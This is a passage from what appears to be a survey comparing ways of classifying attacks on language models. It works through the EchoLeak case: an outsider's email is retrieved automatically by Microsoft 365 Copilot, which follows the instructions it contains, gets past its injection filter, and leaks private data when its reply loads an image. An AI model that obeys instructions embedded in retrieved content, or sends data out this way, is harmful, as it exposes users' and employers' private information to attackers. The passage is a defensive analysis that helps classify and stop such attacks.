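PIAtlas gives rules for adding a new class, and they would suit most lists of categories. Damianakis and Psounis add a class only if it works in a way that no existing class covers, cannot be treated as a technique within an existing class, appears in at least three independent sources and has its own defence. They merge two classes if models turn out to respond to them in the same way. Jailbreaks, injections and poisoning would easily meet the requirement for a separate defence. "RAG poisoning" would too, because a false document needs different remedies from bad training data, although its name is misleading about what the attacker changed.

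Every added dimension produces more empty combinations, and these are hard to interpret. Iyer's grid has two properties and five empty cells. Iyer and colleagues examined each empty cell and concluded that three probably reflect gaps in their collection of papers and two require an attack that defeats two safeguards. Nobody could do that for the 448 combinations of the record described in the previous section, so it is more practical to search for gaps by comparing two fields at a time.

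For most purposes, the sensible compromise is to give each attack a familiar name and add a few fields. A survey might file the stranger's threatening email under "indirect prompt injection" and record that it also defeated safety training and harmed third parties. Readers will recognize the name, and analysts can regroup the attacks by harmed party without rereading every paper.

### EchoLeak under both kinds of scheme

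EchoLeak is easy to label, and it shows what this compromise adds in such a case. In June 2025, the research team Aim Labs disclosed that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, by sending someone an email, even if the victim clicked nothing. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Copilot automatically retrieved the email and followed its instructions, and private data left the system when Copilot's reply loaded an image.

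| Scheme | How it records EchoLeak | What a defender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, injection or poisoning | Prompt injection | Outside text took control, and retraining the model to refuse harmful requests would not help |
| Iyer's grid | Extracting information by indirect injection | The attacker wanted data and used outside content |
| PIAtlas | A manipulated instruction and social engineering | Which kinds of wording the defences should handle better |
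| Access point and harmed party | A third party attacked through retrieved content and harmed the user; trusted instructions were overridden, and safety training was not defeated | Which input to restrict, who could fix the flaw and whom to warn |

The single label is correct, but it would have led many defenders to buy a filter for injected instructions. Copilot already had one, and the email's wording got past it. PIAtlas is the most helpful scheme for improving that filter. It is less helpful to a company deciding whether Copilot should read email from strangers, because it leaves out how the text arrived.

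The record is clearest about responsibility. The user did nothing unusual and had no chance to stop the attack, so only Microsoft, which runs the application, could fix the flaw. The harm is potential unless an investigator finds that someone used the flaw against real victims. But the four parties don't fit an office product perfectly, because the stolen data might belong to the user's employer, which bought Copilot but neither built it nor typed the question. It is reasonable to count the employer as a user if the description mentions this, since the employer would have to warn its own customers.

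None of the four schemes records how the data got out. Yet in the thirteen real incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined, attackers put much of their ingenuity into delivering the text, hiding it or getting data out, and PIAtlas covers none of this. They cite Willison's working assumption that nothing in a model's behaviour makes an agent safe once it has private data, contact with untrusted content and a way to send data out. The record of access point and harmed party covers the untrusted content and indirectly indicates the private data, but it omits the way to send data out.

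An analyst describing a data theft should therefore identify both the attacker's access point and the route by which the data left. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image request. Even if the filter failed to recognise the wording of the next email, blocking that request would stop the email from stealing data the same way, but an attacker might still find another route.
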